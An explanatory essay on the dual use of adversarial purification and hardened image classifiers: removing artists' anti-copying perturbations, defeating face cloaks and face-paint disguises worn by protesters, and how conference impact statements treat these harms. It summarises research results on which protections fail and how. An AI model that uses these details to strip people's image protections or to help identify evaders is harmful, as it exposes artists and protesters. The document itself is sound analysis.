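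Attackers use perturbed training data too. Someone might plant altered pictures on the internet so that any classifier trained on them makes a particular mistake. A developer who collects pictures from many unknown sources therefore has a good reason to purify all of them before training. The DiffPure theorems apply to any small perturbation, including one used for poisoning, so purification should weaken it. However, a purifier can't correct a false label and may leave a large visible trigger in place.

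A developer who purifies a training set keeps the purified copies and trains on them, unlike an operator who discards them. Even a developer who only wants to remove poison, and so isn't misusing the defence, may harm owners by stripping the protection from every picture they didn't want used for training. Nightshade is an especially clear example, because the perturbation that artists use to penalise unauthorised training is the same poison the developer wants to remove.

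### Watermarks in models

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result about adversarial defences and watermarks for models. To watermark a classifier, its owner trains it to give wrong answers to certain secret inputs. If a rival's classifier makes the same unusual mistakes, the rival probably copied the original. The theorem doesn't apply to HiDDeN or TreeRing, which watermark pictures.

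A thief who wants to hide the theft needs to recognise the secret inputs or answer them correctly. A defender against adversarial examples has to do much the same with hostile inputs. Głuch and colleagues use this likeness to show that every classification task that a computer can learn allows at least one of the following:

- **A watermark.** The owner has an accurate classifier and a set of secret inputs that look ordinary. Someone who trained a classifier independently can answer them well, but a thief with limited computation can't.
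- **An adversarial defence.** The defender has an accurate classifier that accepts ordinary inputs. When an attacker with limited computation sends hostile ones, the classifier either keeps its errors low or raises an alarm.
- **A transferable attack.** An attacker can produce inputs that look ordinary but cause errors in every classifier that a defender with comparable resources could build.

The proof models a watermark's maker and its remover as players in a zero-sum game. Such a game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. If the remover does well enough at equilibrium, its strategy can be turned into an adversarial defence. If not, the maker's strategy provides either a watermark or a transferable attack.

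Głuch and colleagues construct a task that has a transferable attack. Half of the task's inputs are encrypted in a way that allows calculations on them without decrypting them. An attacker encrypts a point that is hard to classify, and the defender cannot distinguish it from an ordinary encrypted input. They also prove that any task with a transferable attack contains a form of computational hardness related to cryptography, so simple tasks don't have one.

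Defending a classifier may also remove its watermark, which matters for dual use. Głuch and colleagues note that randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies noisy copies of an input, may accidentally remove hidden behaviours of the kind that these watermarks use. A purifier in front of a stolen classifier might do the same if the watermark's secret inputs depend on small perturbations.

The theorem guarantees at least one of the three options, so it doesn't rule out a model having both a watermark and a defence. Głuch and colleagues construct tasks where both exist, although the watermark in these tasks is secure only against thieves with much less computing power than its owner.

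## Could hardened classifiers be turned against the people they classify?

A purifier can harm people who have good reason to evade the classifier it defends, even if it never removes the protection from anyone's pictures. The same is true of any hardened classifier, meaning one that purification, adversarial training or another defence has made harder to fool.

### The protester and the bank robber

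*Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) points out that a face-recognition system can't tell whether a masked person is a protester or a bank robber. A defence that lets the system identify people in disguise exposes both.

The argument depends on who runs these systems and who can refuse them. According to Albert and colleagues, employers, landlords and the police typically use face recognition on people with less power than themselves, who often have no say. Clearview AI, for example, built an identification service from pictures it had collected online, and required people who wanted to opt out to send it a picture of their government identification. For people in that position, fooling the system may be the only way to avoid being identified. Security researchers nevertheless call anyone who interferes with a system an attacker, whatever the reason.

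Albert and colleagues describe three attacks that can serve the public. Membership inference tests whether a particular picture was in a classifier's training data, which could help someone sue a face-recognition company. Attacks that recover a model could show whether a lender's decisions depend on race or gender. Adversarial examples could let photographers publish protest pictures without exposing the people in them to automatic identification. Purification mainly threatens this last use, because the other attacks don't generally rely on perturbed pictures.

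Song, Shokri and Mittal found in 2019 that adversarial training can make membership inference easier, meaning that it is easier to tell which examples the hardened classifier was trained on. Someone who suspects that a company trained on their photograph could use this to check, but a stranger could also use it to find out whether a particular patient's scan was in a hospital's dataset.

### The case for legitimate attacks

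Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, offer a general defence of such attacks. They coined the term "protective optimization technologies" for tools that let people correct, shift or expose the harm a system does to them, without the operator's cooperation. They describe the design of such a tool as a search for altered inputs x′ that satisfy two aims at once:

minimise C(x → x′) and maximise B(θ*), where θ* is the θ that maximises U(x′; θ).

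Here x stands for the inputs the system would otherwise receive, and C for the resources needed to alter them. The operator chooses the system's settings θ to maximise its own gain U, and B is the benefit to the people affected. Those people look for a change to the inputs that takes few resources and leads the operator, still acting in its own interest, to treat them better.

Their examples include printed eyeglasses and camouflage that defeat face recognition, but they tested the idea on credit scoring, using a dataset of 1,000 German loan applications. In the simulation, volunteers take out and repay carefully chosen loans. When the bank retrains its model, it then refuses fewer reliable applicants who have little money in their accounts. Adding ten such loans to 800 training examples reduced wrongful refusals in that group by nine. It also led the model to approve more loans that borrowers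 would not repay, which shifted some of the harm to the bank.

Kulynych and colleagues argue that asking the operator to fix a system can't work if the system's purpose is itself harmful. A surveillance system, for example, could recognise people of every skin colour equally well and still deprive all of them of privacy.

Operators may object that using these tools is gaming the system. Kulynych and colleagues answer that they intend the tools for social justice, to serve people with few other ways to respond. Their answer leaves open who decides which causes qualify. They also concede that the side with more knowledge and resources is likely to gain most in an arms race, which is a serious problem for protesters facing a government.

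### An arms race over face recognition

Albert and colleagues imagine how such a race might go. A government uses face recognition to suppress a peaceful protest, and the protesters put on masks. The government adopts a system that can recognise partly hidden faces, so the protesters switch to clothing with adversarial patterns. The government then hardens its system with a toolkit from the Chinese company Baidu, and the protesters start wearing 3D-printed adversarial glasses. Finally, the government stops using faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk.

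The scenario shows how a security contest can lead to more invasive surveillance, but it is weaker evidence against hardening. The government turns to iris and gait recognition because the glasses have defeated its face recogniser, and it would have had less reason to switch if hardening had worked against them. The choice of toolkit also shows how hard it is to separate defence from attack in this field, since Baidu's own paper describes the software in its title as a way to generate adversarial examples.

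The argument that hardened classifiers could be turned against the people they classify depends on how well evasion works. If protesters can't reliably evade face recognition, hardening it takes little away from them.

### Fawkes, LowKey and newer recognisers

A face recogniser converts each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face, and looks for stored pictures with similar embeddings. Face cloaks such as Fawkes, released in July 2020, and LowKey, released in January 2021, add protective perturbations to photographs before people post them. A company that collects cloaked photographs stores misleading embeddings, so a later, unaltered photograph from a security camera should not match them. The makers of a cloak don't know which recogniser the company will use, so they compute the perturbation against recognisers they have and hope it also works on others.

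*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested both cloaking tools on pictures of 530 celebrities. In each run, one person had cloaked every picture they had posted, and the recogniser tried to identify that person in new, uncloaked pictures. An ordinary recogniser failed on 55% to 77% of the new pictures, depending on the cloak, compared with 8% for people who used no cloak.

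The researchers then hardened the recogniser by running the public cloaking tools on other people's pictures and training it to give cloaked and uncloaked pictures of the same person similar embeddings. The hardened recogniser identified people who had used cloaks as reliably as everyone else. This was easier than ordinary adversarial training because people can't change a cloak in response to the training once they have posted the picture.

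A company could also defeat the cloaks without trying to. The original Fawkes substantially raised the error rate of only one recogniser, the one its designers had used to compute the cloaks. An April 2021 update made its new target recogniser get every test picture wrong, but it failed against MagFace, published a month earlier. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a recogniser that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built from CLIP, a general-purpose image model that OpenAI had released in the same month as LowKey.

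Updating the cloak didn't restore lost protection. When half of a person's pictures carried the old version of Fawkes and half the new one, the recogniser that the new version was designed to fool made errors only 6% of the time. As with protected artworks, the company keeps the pictures it has collected and can adapt its recogniser after people have cloaked them. Even one uncloaked picture online can greatly weaken the protection, and most people already have several.

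Radiya-Dixit and colleagues warn that cloaks may leave some people worse off by encouraging cautious people to post pictures they would otherwise keep private. This is a reason to publish research that breaks cloaks, since users can't judge the risk if only surveillance companies know about it.

### Cloaks in 2026

Some newer cloaks were tested on images unlike those that real recognition systems use. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) examined how researchers had tested thirteen methods for protecting or disguising faces. Real systems find the face, rotate and scale it to a standard position, and crop it. LowKey's designers accounted for this in 2021, but the designers of every later method whose tests Parlayıcı and colleagues could check gave recognisers the whole photograph or a rough crop.

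The table shows the share of protected photographs that recognisers failed to match to the person's own unprotected photograph. The basic perturbation spreads its changes evenly across the picture, while the targeted one, an earlier design by the same researchers, concentrates them on the face. The last column shows the share after the researchers redesigned each perturbation to allow for the rotation and scaling.

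| Recognisers | Perturbation | Whole photograph | Realistic input | Redesigned, realistic input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four older models | Basic | 54.8% | 24.4% | 74.6% |
| Four older models | Targeted | 92.9% | 86.0% | 98.2% |
| Three newer models | Basic | 40.9% | 1.9% | 47.3% |
| Three newer models | Targeted | 75.5% | 35.1% | 83.9% |

Most of the loss came from resampling, which recalculates the pixels when a system resizes a picture. The targeted perturbation weakened because it was computed for a different face size from the one the recogniser received. The basic perturbation depended on which points the system sampled, so even a shift of half a pixel in the resized picture could ruin it. Commercial services showed a similar gap. The laboratory method predicted that 72.0% of photographs with the basic perturbation would escape recognition, but only 13.1% escaped Face++ and 8.0% escaped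 Amazon Rekognition. The redesign raised the success of the two perturbations against Face++ by 27.3 and 43.4 percentage points.

Published success rates overstate what many cloaks achieve, but good cloaks can work against current recognisers. Parlayıcı and colleagues tested their own designs, and their results don't show that the protection will last against the next generation of recognisers. For now, though, hardening recognisers could remove the protection that good cloaks provide.

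This misuse would affect more people if more people used cloaks. People have downloaded Fawkes nearly a million times, but few regularly cloak the photographs they share, according to *AuraMask* (Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues, 2026). One reason is that the changes are visible enough to spoil a picture. The researchers therefore trained protective filters to look like popular Instagram filters. Against open-source recognisers, these filters worked about as well as LowKey and better than Fawkes, and the 630 participants in a study found them significantly more acceptable than earlier cloaks.

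Cloaks also don't protect against every misuse of a photograph. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an attacker who obtains the embedding of a photograph cloaked with Fawkes and uses it to generate a new picture of the face. One recogniser designed for phones still often accepted the generated picture as the real person.

### Paint, glasses and clothing

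Protesters can't edit the pictures a police camera takes, so they have to change their appearance. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that this puts protesters in a stronger position than people who cloak photographs, because protesters can respond to the operator's defence. Hardening could therefore matter more against disguises than against cloaked photographs, provided the disguises work.

Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, tested face paint because ordinary people may find it hard to reproduce the glasses and clothing from earlier research. They searched for patterns of stripes and chevrons that would confuse several face recognisers, painted them on 20 people, and took 1,120 photographs, some without paint. The table gives the share of comparisons the recognisers got right, averaged over ten models.

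| Face paint | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.5% |
| Random pattern | 94.9% |
| Best pattern with a limited choice of colours | 82.8% |
| Best pattern with any colours | 80.2% |

The effect varied widely between models. The best pattern reduced one older model's accuracy to 48.7%, but five of the ten models stayed above 90%, including all three based on transformers, a newer type of neural network. The same pattern had looked far more effective in simulation, where an image generator added the paint and average accuracy fell to 26.2%.

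The photographs were sharp and evenly lit, which made recognition easier than it would be in a crowd. Several participants also reported that their phones wouldn't unlock while they wore the paint. Still, a protester would be unwise to rely on paint when most of the stronger models can still recognise the face under it. Borsukiewicz and colleagues say that covering the face usually gives simpler and stronger anonymity, and that paint is better suited to making mass surveillance harder.

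Disguises and patterned clothing can still be a visible protest when hardening stops them from fooling a face recogniser. Smart (2021), in *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning*, describes the Dazzle Club, whose members walk through London in unusual make-up to protest against police face recognition.

### What would a purifier add?

Purification seems poorly suited to defeating face paint. The narrowest stripes that Borsukiewicz and colleagues allowed were a sixteenth of the picture's width, and noise strong enough to erase them would probably also erase much of the face. An operator would more likely train the recogniser on painted faces.

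A purifier is a more plausible threat to cloaked photographs, because their perturbations are small. A company could purify every picture it collects without knowing which ones are cloaked. Purification would add little against Fawkes and LowKey, since newer recognisers defeated both without it. It could add more against the redesigned perturbations from Parlayıcı and colleagues, which still work on newer recognisers.

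Even there, purification may not remove the cloak. The targeted perturbation is smoother than the basic one, and smooth perturbations were the most effective in Kassis and colleagues' attacks on DiffPure, although they computed theirs with full knowledge of the purifier. A filter that mainly shifts colours might also survive, because DiffPure can't correct such changes. Finding out how much protection remains would require testing purified cloaks against current recognisers.

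The evidence so far supports a modest version of the worry. Hardening a classifier can block a way of evading it, but most people already had little chance of evading face recognition, and ordinary progress in the technology has been reducing that chance anyway.

### Who benefits from hardened classifiers

The same robustness protects people in other settings. Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018), in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, discuss stickers that make a self-driving car misread a stop sign, and altered cheques that a bank's software reads as worth more than they are. They also cite an experiment in which poisoned training data changed the recommended drug doses of a tenth of patients by 359%. A purifier in front of a trained classifier wouldn't prevent that poisoning, but it might stop an altered medical scan from fooling the classifier into supporting a false insurance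 claim. It could also help a website catch an abusive picture that someone has perturbed to get past its filter.

People affected by the classifiers in self-driving cars and content filters usually want them to be right. A passenger wants the car to recognise the stop sign, and the victim of an abusive picture wants the filter to catch it. In a surveillance system, the harm often comes from correct answers, so a more reliable classifier does more harm. The same defence may be used in both cases, so its robust accuracy does not show whether it will do good.

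This part of the debate, like the argument about protesters, relies mostly on scenarios. Stickers on stop signs and adversarial glasses have both fooled classifiers in research, but that doesn't show how often people use them outside research.

Armed forces are interested in both hardening classifiers and evading them. In 2019 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) to make machine learning "safe and incapable of being deceived". Albert and colleagues object that DARPA did not say in the announcement who might deceive the systems or from whom they should be safe. The Luxembourg Army funded the research on face paint, and Borsukiewicz and colleagues mention military uses for patterns in inconspicuous colours, which makes the protester's disguise dual-use as well.

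### What vendors could do

Albert and colleagues base their proposals on efforts to restrain the commercial spyware industry, whose products authoritarian governments have used against activists and dissidents. They ask companies that sell machine-learning systems to:

- follow the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, and investigate how clients might use a product to violate those rights;
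- refuse clients with poor human-rights records, and refuse to harden a system where doing so would endanger civil liberties, for example when an authoritarian government uses it against protesters;
- build products that record how clients use them and what attacks they face, and that switch themselves off when they detect misuse.

They also want the engineers who secure these products to ask where clients will deploy them and what safeguards exist.

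Of the proposals, refusing to harden a system addresses the harm most directly, and it leaves companies free to protect cars and hospitals. Refusal works best when the client needs the vendor's help. Adversarial training requires access to the classifier and considerable expertise, so a vendor may have some leverage. The vendor has less leverage when a published purifier would suffice, because a government with competent engineers could add one itself.

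Logging attempts to fool a face recogniser could backfire, because the log also lists people who tried to avoid identification. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a detector that found pictures cloaked with Fawkes or LowKey with 99.8% precision and recall, so it missed very few and raised very few false alarms. They warn that the police might single out people who use such tools. In 2018, Siva Kumar and colleagues had recommended logging attacks to help investigators trace and prosecute attackers, but the same records would help trace a dissident. A vendor that wants to protect human rights would have to keep those logs away from the client it is monitoring.

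Albert and colleagues admit that voluntary measures have struggled to stop abusive governments from using spyware. But public pressure has sometimes worked on companies. Smart reports that several large companies stopped selling face recognition in June 2020, after researchers, protesters and their own employees objected.

Smart and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues both prefer legal limits on face recognition to better ways of evading it. If the police are banned from using face recognition at a protest and obey the ban, nobody there needs adversarial glasses, and the recogniser's robustness doesn't matter. Several US cities had already banned their police from using the technology by 2020, but such laws are least likely under the governments that protesters most need to hide from.

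## How do authors and conferences assess the impact of defence research?

Researchers decide whether to publish a method for hardening classifiers before vendors decide which clients get a classifier hardened with it. Since 2020, the main machine-learning conferences have asked researchers to consider how their work might affect society, but they give authors a lot of discretion in how they do this. In 2020, about half of the impact statements in papers on adversarial attacks and defences named no negative effect.

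### The NeurIPS statement of 2020

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, first required a statement of broader impact in 2020. Authors had to describe the ethical aspects of their work and its future consequences for society, and to "discuss both positive and negative outcomes". They received little official guidance beyond that, according to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research*, which studied a sample of the statements.

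NeurIPS let authors write that a discussion of impact did not apply if their work was very theoretical, or so general that they foresaw no particular application. People designing a purifier would have had a weaker claim to this exception than theorists, because they already had an application in mind.

NeurIPS reviewers judged papers on technical contribution alone, according to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020). If someone flagged a paper for ethical concerns, a second group of reviewers with expertise in ethics examined it, and NeurIPS accepted it only if they approved. If a paper's impact statement overlooked a harm, the omission could therefore affect the decision only if a reviewer noticed the harm.

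### The checklist that replaced it

A year later, the organisers replaced the separate impact statement with a question in a checklist. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, explain that authors wanted more guidance and more freedom over where to discuss impact. The checklist therefore covers general research practice, including limitations and reproducibility, and lets authors discuss harmful effects wherever it suits the paper. *Examining responsibility and deliberation* (2022) describes the new impact statement as encouraged but not required, with a focus on negative effects.

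NeurIPS 2026 rejects any submission without the checklist. Question 10 asks whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" and justify the answer in a sentence or two. The guidance lists harms such as disinformation, surveillance, unfair decisions about particular groups, and threats to privacy or security. It also suggests ways to reduce harm, including restricted release of models, monitoring for misuse, and "providing defenses in addition to attacks".

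In the last suggestion, a defence is a remedy for the harm an attack might do. That is often right, but the guidance includes no example of a defence that itself does harm, so an author who has built a defence could easily conclude that the question does not apply to them.

Other parts of the guidance fit purification well. NeurIPS asks authors to consider harms that could arise when a technology works as intended, when it gives wrong results in intended use, and when someone misuses it. In the first case, a purifier might help a face recogniser identify protesters more reliably. In the second, an operator might trust an inflated robust accuracy figure. In the third, someone might remove the protection from paintings in order to copy them. An author who worked through these cases carefully would probably find all three harms.

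But authors may never reach that step, because the NeurIPS guidance also requires them to point out a harmful application only if there is "a direct path" to it. In one of its examples, a better image generator has a direct path to deepfakes, so its authors could reasonably mention them. In the other, a generic method for training neural networks might help someone build a deepfake generator faster, but its authors need not say so.

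Question 11 covers safeguards for models and datasets with a high risk of misuse, such as language models, image generators and collections of pictures from the internet. A purifier may not need a new model or dataset. For example, *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* introduces SSNI, which runs on existing, publicly available diffusion models. Safeguards on newly released models would do little to prevent misuse of such a method.

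The code of ethics in the 2026 NeurIPS handbook is stricter and strongly discourages work that people could use to deny others their privacy, freedom of speech or liberty. Read literally, that would cover any general method for hardening classifiers, since a government could apply the method to face recognition. NeurIPS accepts plenty of such research, so it can't intend the literal reading, and authors have to guess which work the code discourages.

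### ICML's impact statement

ICML, another major machine-learning conference, still requires a separate impact statement in 2026. Its description of the required content is nearly identical to the NeurIPS requirement of 2020, but authors whose work has only the familiar consequences of advancing machine learning can copy two standard sentences. These mention many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML encourages authors to consider whether they need to write more, and warns that the statement will be visible if someone later flags the paper for ethics review.

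ICML's *Research Ethics* expects authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks "directly associated" with their methods, applications or data, and to discuss them thoughtfully. But it accepts that some risks may fall outside a paper's scope, particularly those from general-purpose methods "being applied in unforeseeable or speculative ways".

The table compares some practical differences between the rules.

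| | NeurIPS 2020 | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where authors discuss impact | Separate section | Anywhere in the paper, plus a checklist answer | Separate section |
| Does the discussion use up the page limit? | No | Yes, but the checklist doesn't | No |
| Shortest permitted response | "Not applicable", for theoretical or very general work | "No" or "N/A", with a brief reason | Two standard sentences |
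| Role of ethics reviewers | Had to approve flagged papers | Comment on flagged papers but can't reject them | Comment on flagged papers but can't reject them |

At both conferences, the programme chairs can now reject a paper on ethical grounds, but only in extreme cases. They are unlikely to reject one because its author overlooked a harm.

### Impact statements in 91 papers

*Adversarial for Good?* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2021) used the 2020 NeurIPS statements to examine what researchers on adversarial attacks and defences assume. Two of the team's four members had also worked on *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, and a third on *POTs*, so they already believed that attacks on AI systems can serve the public.

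NeurIPS had accepted 1,918 papers that year. The researchers searched the titles automatically for "robust", "poison", "steal", "attack" and the letters "adversar", and dropped titles containing "generative adversarial", which usually refers to a way of training generators. They checked the remaining 154 papers by hand and kept the 91 that dealt with adversarial examples, poisoned training data, stolen models, or defences against any of these. They left out membership inference and other attacks on the privacy of training data. Sixteen of the 91 were spotlight papers, a distinction that reflects high reviewer scores.

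To decide what to track, all four researchers read most of the spotlight papers and noted recurring themes. They chose two assumptions. One is that AI systems should be robust, whatever they are for. The other is that people who attack systems are bad and people who defend them are good. They had also planned to track the idea that technology is neutral, but couldn't judge it reliably from the statements.

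All four researchers then coded every spotlight paper, and two randomly assigned researchers coded each of the other papers. They discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. The table gives the main results for the 88 papers that included a statement.

| Feature of the statement | Yes | No | Could not be judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly repeats conclusions or future work | 58 | 30 | – |
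| Names no negative impact | 43 | 45 | – |
| Names a security harm | 23 | 65 | – |
| Names a harm to society other than security | 13 | 75 | – |
| Names harms of the wider field | 13 | 75 | – |
| Names an environmental harm | 5 | 83 | – |
| Gives a specific application | 36 | 52 | – |
| Treats robustness as good in itself | 62 | 11 | 15 |
| Treats attackers as bad and defenders as good | 38 | 8 | 42 |

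NeurIPS had told authors to discuss negative outcomes, yet 43 of the 88 statements mentioned none. The most common harm in the others was to security, usually because adversaries might use a published attack. That concern is sensible for a paper that introduces an attack, but it doesn't prompt anyone to ask what harm a defence might do. Only 13 statements mentioned another kind of harm to society.

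The assumptions about values were even more common among the statements the researchers could judge. Of those, 62 of 73 treated robustness as good in itself, and 38 of 46 treated attackers as bad and defenders as good. Authors often called people who use attacks "malicious" or "malevolent".

One of the 91 papers was *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (2020), which proposes a new measure of the boundary between a classifier's labels. Its impact section predicts benefits for self-driving cars and cybersecurity, and greater reliability when inputs are accidentally corrupted, then discusses future research. It mentions no harms, nor any system that people might have good reason to want less robust.

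A few authors took a different view. Albert and colleagues quote the statement in *DVERGE*, a 2020 paper by Huanrui Yang and others on making groups of classifiers more robust. Yang and colleagues wrote that because much machine-learning research is fundamental, nobody can restrict a method of making classifiers more robust to "positive-impact applications", however one defines "positive".

This is close to the point about protesters and bank robbers in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, and it applies equally to purifiers.

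Albert and colleagues still object that the quotation treats robustness as a neutral tool that anyone might use well or badly, when a technology can favour some people over others. For example, a faster way to process large datasets mainly helps those who already have them.

That criticism fits hardened face recognition well, because governments and large companies run most of the systems that people want to evade. It fits stripping protections from artwork less well, because the person who benefits may be someone at home with a downloaded image generator, who is no more powerful than the artist. The copier's advantage comes mainly from acting after the artist has published the protected work.

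### How far the count can be trusted

The figures for named harms are fairly reliable, because a reader can check whether a statement mentions surveillance or misuse. Judgements about values are less certain. An author who writes that robustness will make self-driving cars safer values it for protecting passengers, and might be horrified to see it used against protesters. The researchers' category is closer to "good regardless of context", and a short statement with one positive example gives little evidence about whether its author would accept that view.

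It is also hard to know why an author leaves out a harm. The author may believe that defence is always good, nobody in the group may have thought of the harm, or they may have been short of time before the deadline. Albert and colleagues allow for this by making their conclusion conditional on the statements accurately reflecting authors' values. They don't report how often the coders disagreed before discussing a paper, which would have helped readers judge how clear the categories were.

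The main limitation of the published results for assessing defences is that they combine attack and defence papers. Researchers who present an attack have an obvious harm to mention, so defence papers may have named harms less often than the overall figure of 45 out of 88 suggests, though the published totals can't confirm this.

Albert and colleagues also draw on the three papers without statements, whose authors described their work as theoretical or said it had no foreseeable effect on society. The reviewers who summarised the discussion of these papers nevertheless mentioned benefits to the field, which Albert and colleagues see as a contradiction unless the field is cut off from society. This inference seems a little hasty, because a theorem can be useful to other theorists long before anyone can say how it will benefit the public.

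Funding may influence what researchers consider important, though there is less evidence for this. Of the 91 papers, 60 had non-military government funding, 32 had military funding and 28 had industry funding; some had more than one kind. Authors generally did not discuss how funding might affect their work's impact. Albert and colleagues caution that military funding doesn't necessarily lead to offensive technology, and they don't compare the statements in military-funded papers with those in other papers.

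The count predates the checklist, so it can't show whether the newer rules changed what authors write. That should now be easier to investigate, because ICML will publish the original submissions, reviews and authors' replies alongside the final versions of the papers it accepts in 2026. Researchers could check whether reviewers pointed out a harm the paper had left out and whether the authors then added it.

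### Statements in recent defence papers

Five examples illustrate how defence papers treat harm, but they are too few to show how common each approach is.

| Paper | Year | Defence | Treatment of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* | 2020 | Measure of robustness | Names benefits only |
| *DVERGE* | 2020 | More robust groups of classifiers | Accepts that no such technique can serve good uses only |
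| *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* | 2025 | Purifier | Presents the method as a remedy for malicious changes |
| *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* | 2025 | Purifier | Mentions ethical considerations but names no misuse |
| *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* | 2026 | Removal of backdoors | Answers that the question about safeguards does not apply |

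*DVERGE* acknowledges the problem most clearly, although the passage that Albert and colleagues quote doesn't identify a particular victim. *Backdoor Mitigation* comes closest to denying harm, but its answer addresses only the question about safeguards.

SSNI's designers wrote their own impact statement instead of using ICML's standard sentences. They begin by writing that the work raises "important ethical considerations that we have carefully addressed". The rest is mostly about good experimental practice. They describe the method as fair, without explaining to whom, and say they used public benchmark datasets and a wide range of attacks. They also say that the defence could make AI systems more reliable, and promise to work with other researchers on responsible use.

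Testing against many attacks does address one of the harms of purification, since operators are less likely to place too much trust in a properly tested defence. SSNI's designers used the demanding PGD+EOT attack and reported that their method raised DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than one percentage point. A reader of the paper would not overestimate how much SSNI helps in that case. But the statement leaves out the people who might be harmed even if every number in the paper is right.

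The method suggests one such harm. DiffPure adds the same amount of noise to every picture, whereas SSNI estimates how far each picture is from ordinary clean ones and adds more noise to those further away. In the designers' tests, the estimated distance rose steadily as the perturbation budget increased from zero to 8/255. On CIFAR-10, using SSNI improved DiffPure's accuracy on clean pictures by 3.58 percentage points.

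Shan and colleagues had pointed out that a purifier that damages clean pictures is a nuisance to someone copying art from a folder of downloaded paintings, some protected and some not. If protective perturbations raise SSNI's estimate as attacks do, SSNI would purify the protected paintings more heavily and leave the others closer to their original state. Its designers did not test this, and paintings may be unusual enough to raise the estimate without any protection. Even so, readers would have learned more about the effects of the work from a sentence on this possibility than from the assurance that its ethical considerations had been addressed.

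Both purification papers in the table imply, by how they set up the problem, that purification removes only malicious perturbations, though neither impact statement claims this outright. SSNI's designers describe purification as the removal of "adversarial noise" and introduce adversarial examples as a security threat. Their impact statement doesn't mention that someone might have added the noise to protect a picture.

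### Papers that break protections

Papers that test protections against copying have to mention someone who tries to copy the protected work, because the tests depend on such a person. Zhao and colleagues built their tests around one, and Xu and colleagues treat DiffPure, a purification defence, as an attack. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues defeated two face cloaks and also warn that cloaks can give a false sense of security.

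A security paper normally begins with a threat model, which describes who the adversary is and what the adversary can do. In a paper about protected pictures, the adversary is the person using the purifier. In a paper about hardening a classifier, the adversary is the person who altered the picture, and the purifier's operator is the one who needs help. The same software is therefore an attack in one kind of paper and a defence in the other. Each kind tends to discuss the harm that fits its own threat model, so researchers who study protected pictures aren't necessarily more conscientious than those who design purifiers.

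Describing a copier doesn't assess a paper's impact either. An author can explain in detail how someone might strip a protection without considering whether publishing the method makes that easier. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues go further, because their warning is also a reason to publish: people who rely on a cloak need to know that it fails. That argument is much easier to make for a paper that defeats a protection than for one about a new classifier defence, whose tests don't show whether Glaze still works.

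### Effort and incentives

To write a useful impact statement, a designer of purifiers may need to know about image generators, style mimicry and the privacy of photographs, none of which a paper on classifier robustness requires. Only 28 of the 88 statements studied by Albert and colleagues cited other work, which suggests that few authors looked for research on the effects of their methods. Conferences offer limited help. In 2026, ICML still refers authors to a post written for NeurIPS in 2020 for advice on writing impact statements.

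Conference rules also give authors a reason to write little about misuse. In a 2026 NeurIPS submission on a new purifier, a discussion of possible misuse takes space from the nine pages that the group also needs for its method and results. The group can instead answer "no" or "N/A" on the checklist, which has no page limit, and add a short justification. NeurIPS says that such answers are generally not grounds for rejection.

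ICML's impact statement does not count toward the page limit, but using the standard sentences is still easier than writing a detailed one. A detailed paragraph about removing artists' protections might also lead a reviewer to flag the paper for ethics review, while the standard sentences would probably attract no attention. Most flagged papers may pass that review without difficulty, but an author close to a deadline could understandably prefer to avoid the risk.

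The 2026 NeurIPS handbook tells reviewers that they should generally reward authors for being open about negative effects, and encourages them to consider whether any critical points are missing. The organisers had promised similar guidance when they introduced the conference's checklist. How well the guidance works depends on the reviewers, who often specialise in the same field as the authors and may overlook the same harms.

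Stricter rules might not help much. When NeurIPS required almost all authors to include an impact statement in 2020, two thirds of the statements in the study mainly repeated conclusions or plans for future work. An author who must name a harm but doesn't believe in it can always write that any technology might be misused, which would satisfy a reviewer completing a form but give artists no useful information.

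### Does a purifier have a direct path to harm?

Authors who leave out misuse can fairly argue that a purifier is a general method and nobody can list all its possible uses. If designers of defences had to discuss every remote use, impact statements would fill with speculation, and readers would learn to skip them. Both conferences accept this argument in their guidance.

Whether the designer of a purifier is excused depends on how remote the harmful use is. Of the two NeurIPS examples, a purifier is in most respects closer to the image generator than to the faster training method. Someone with the training method must still build a deepfake generator before doing any harm, while a purifier already turns one picture into another and needs only a protected picture as input.

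Using a published purifier to help imitate a painter still takes some work. Purifiers for CIFAR-10 handle images far too small for this purpose, and Zhao and colleagues had to adapt DiffPure before it worked well on larger ones, though their changes were modest.

The answer also depends on when the paper appeared. Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure in 2022, before Glaze came out. Fawkes and LowKey already existed to protect photographs, so someone might have seen the connection, but nobody could reasonably have expected the designers to predict a contest over the imitation of artists' styles. If ICML's present exception for unforeseeable or speculative uses had applied then, it would have covered most of what followed.

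By the time SSNI appeared in 2025, it was much harder to excuse ignoring the misuse of diffusion-based purifiers as unforeseeable or speculative. Zhao and colleagues published their tests of DiffPure on protected pictures in 2023, and later groups used it as a standard method for removing protections. SSNI's designers could still have argued that their improvement made little difference to copiers, and readers could then have examined that claim.

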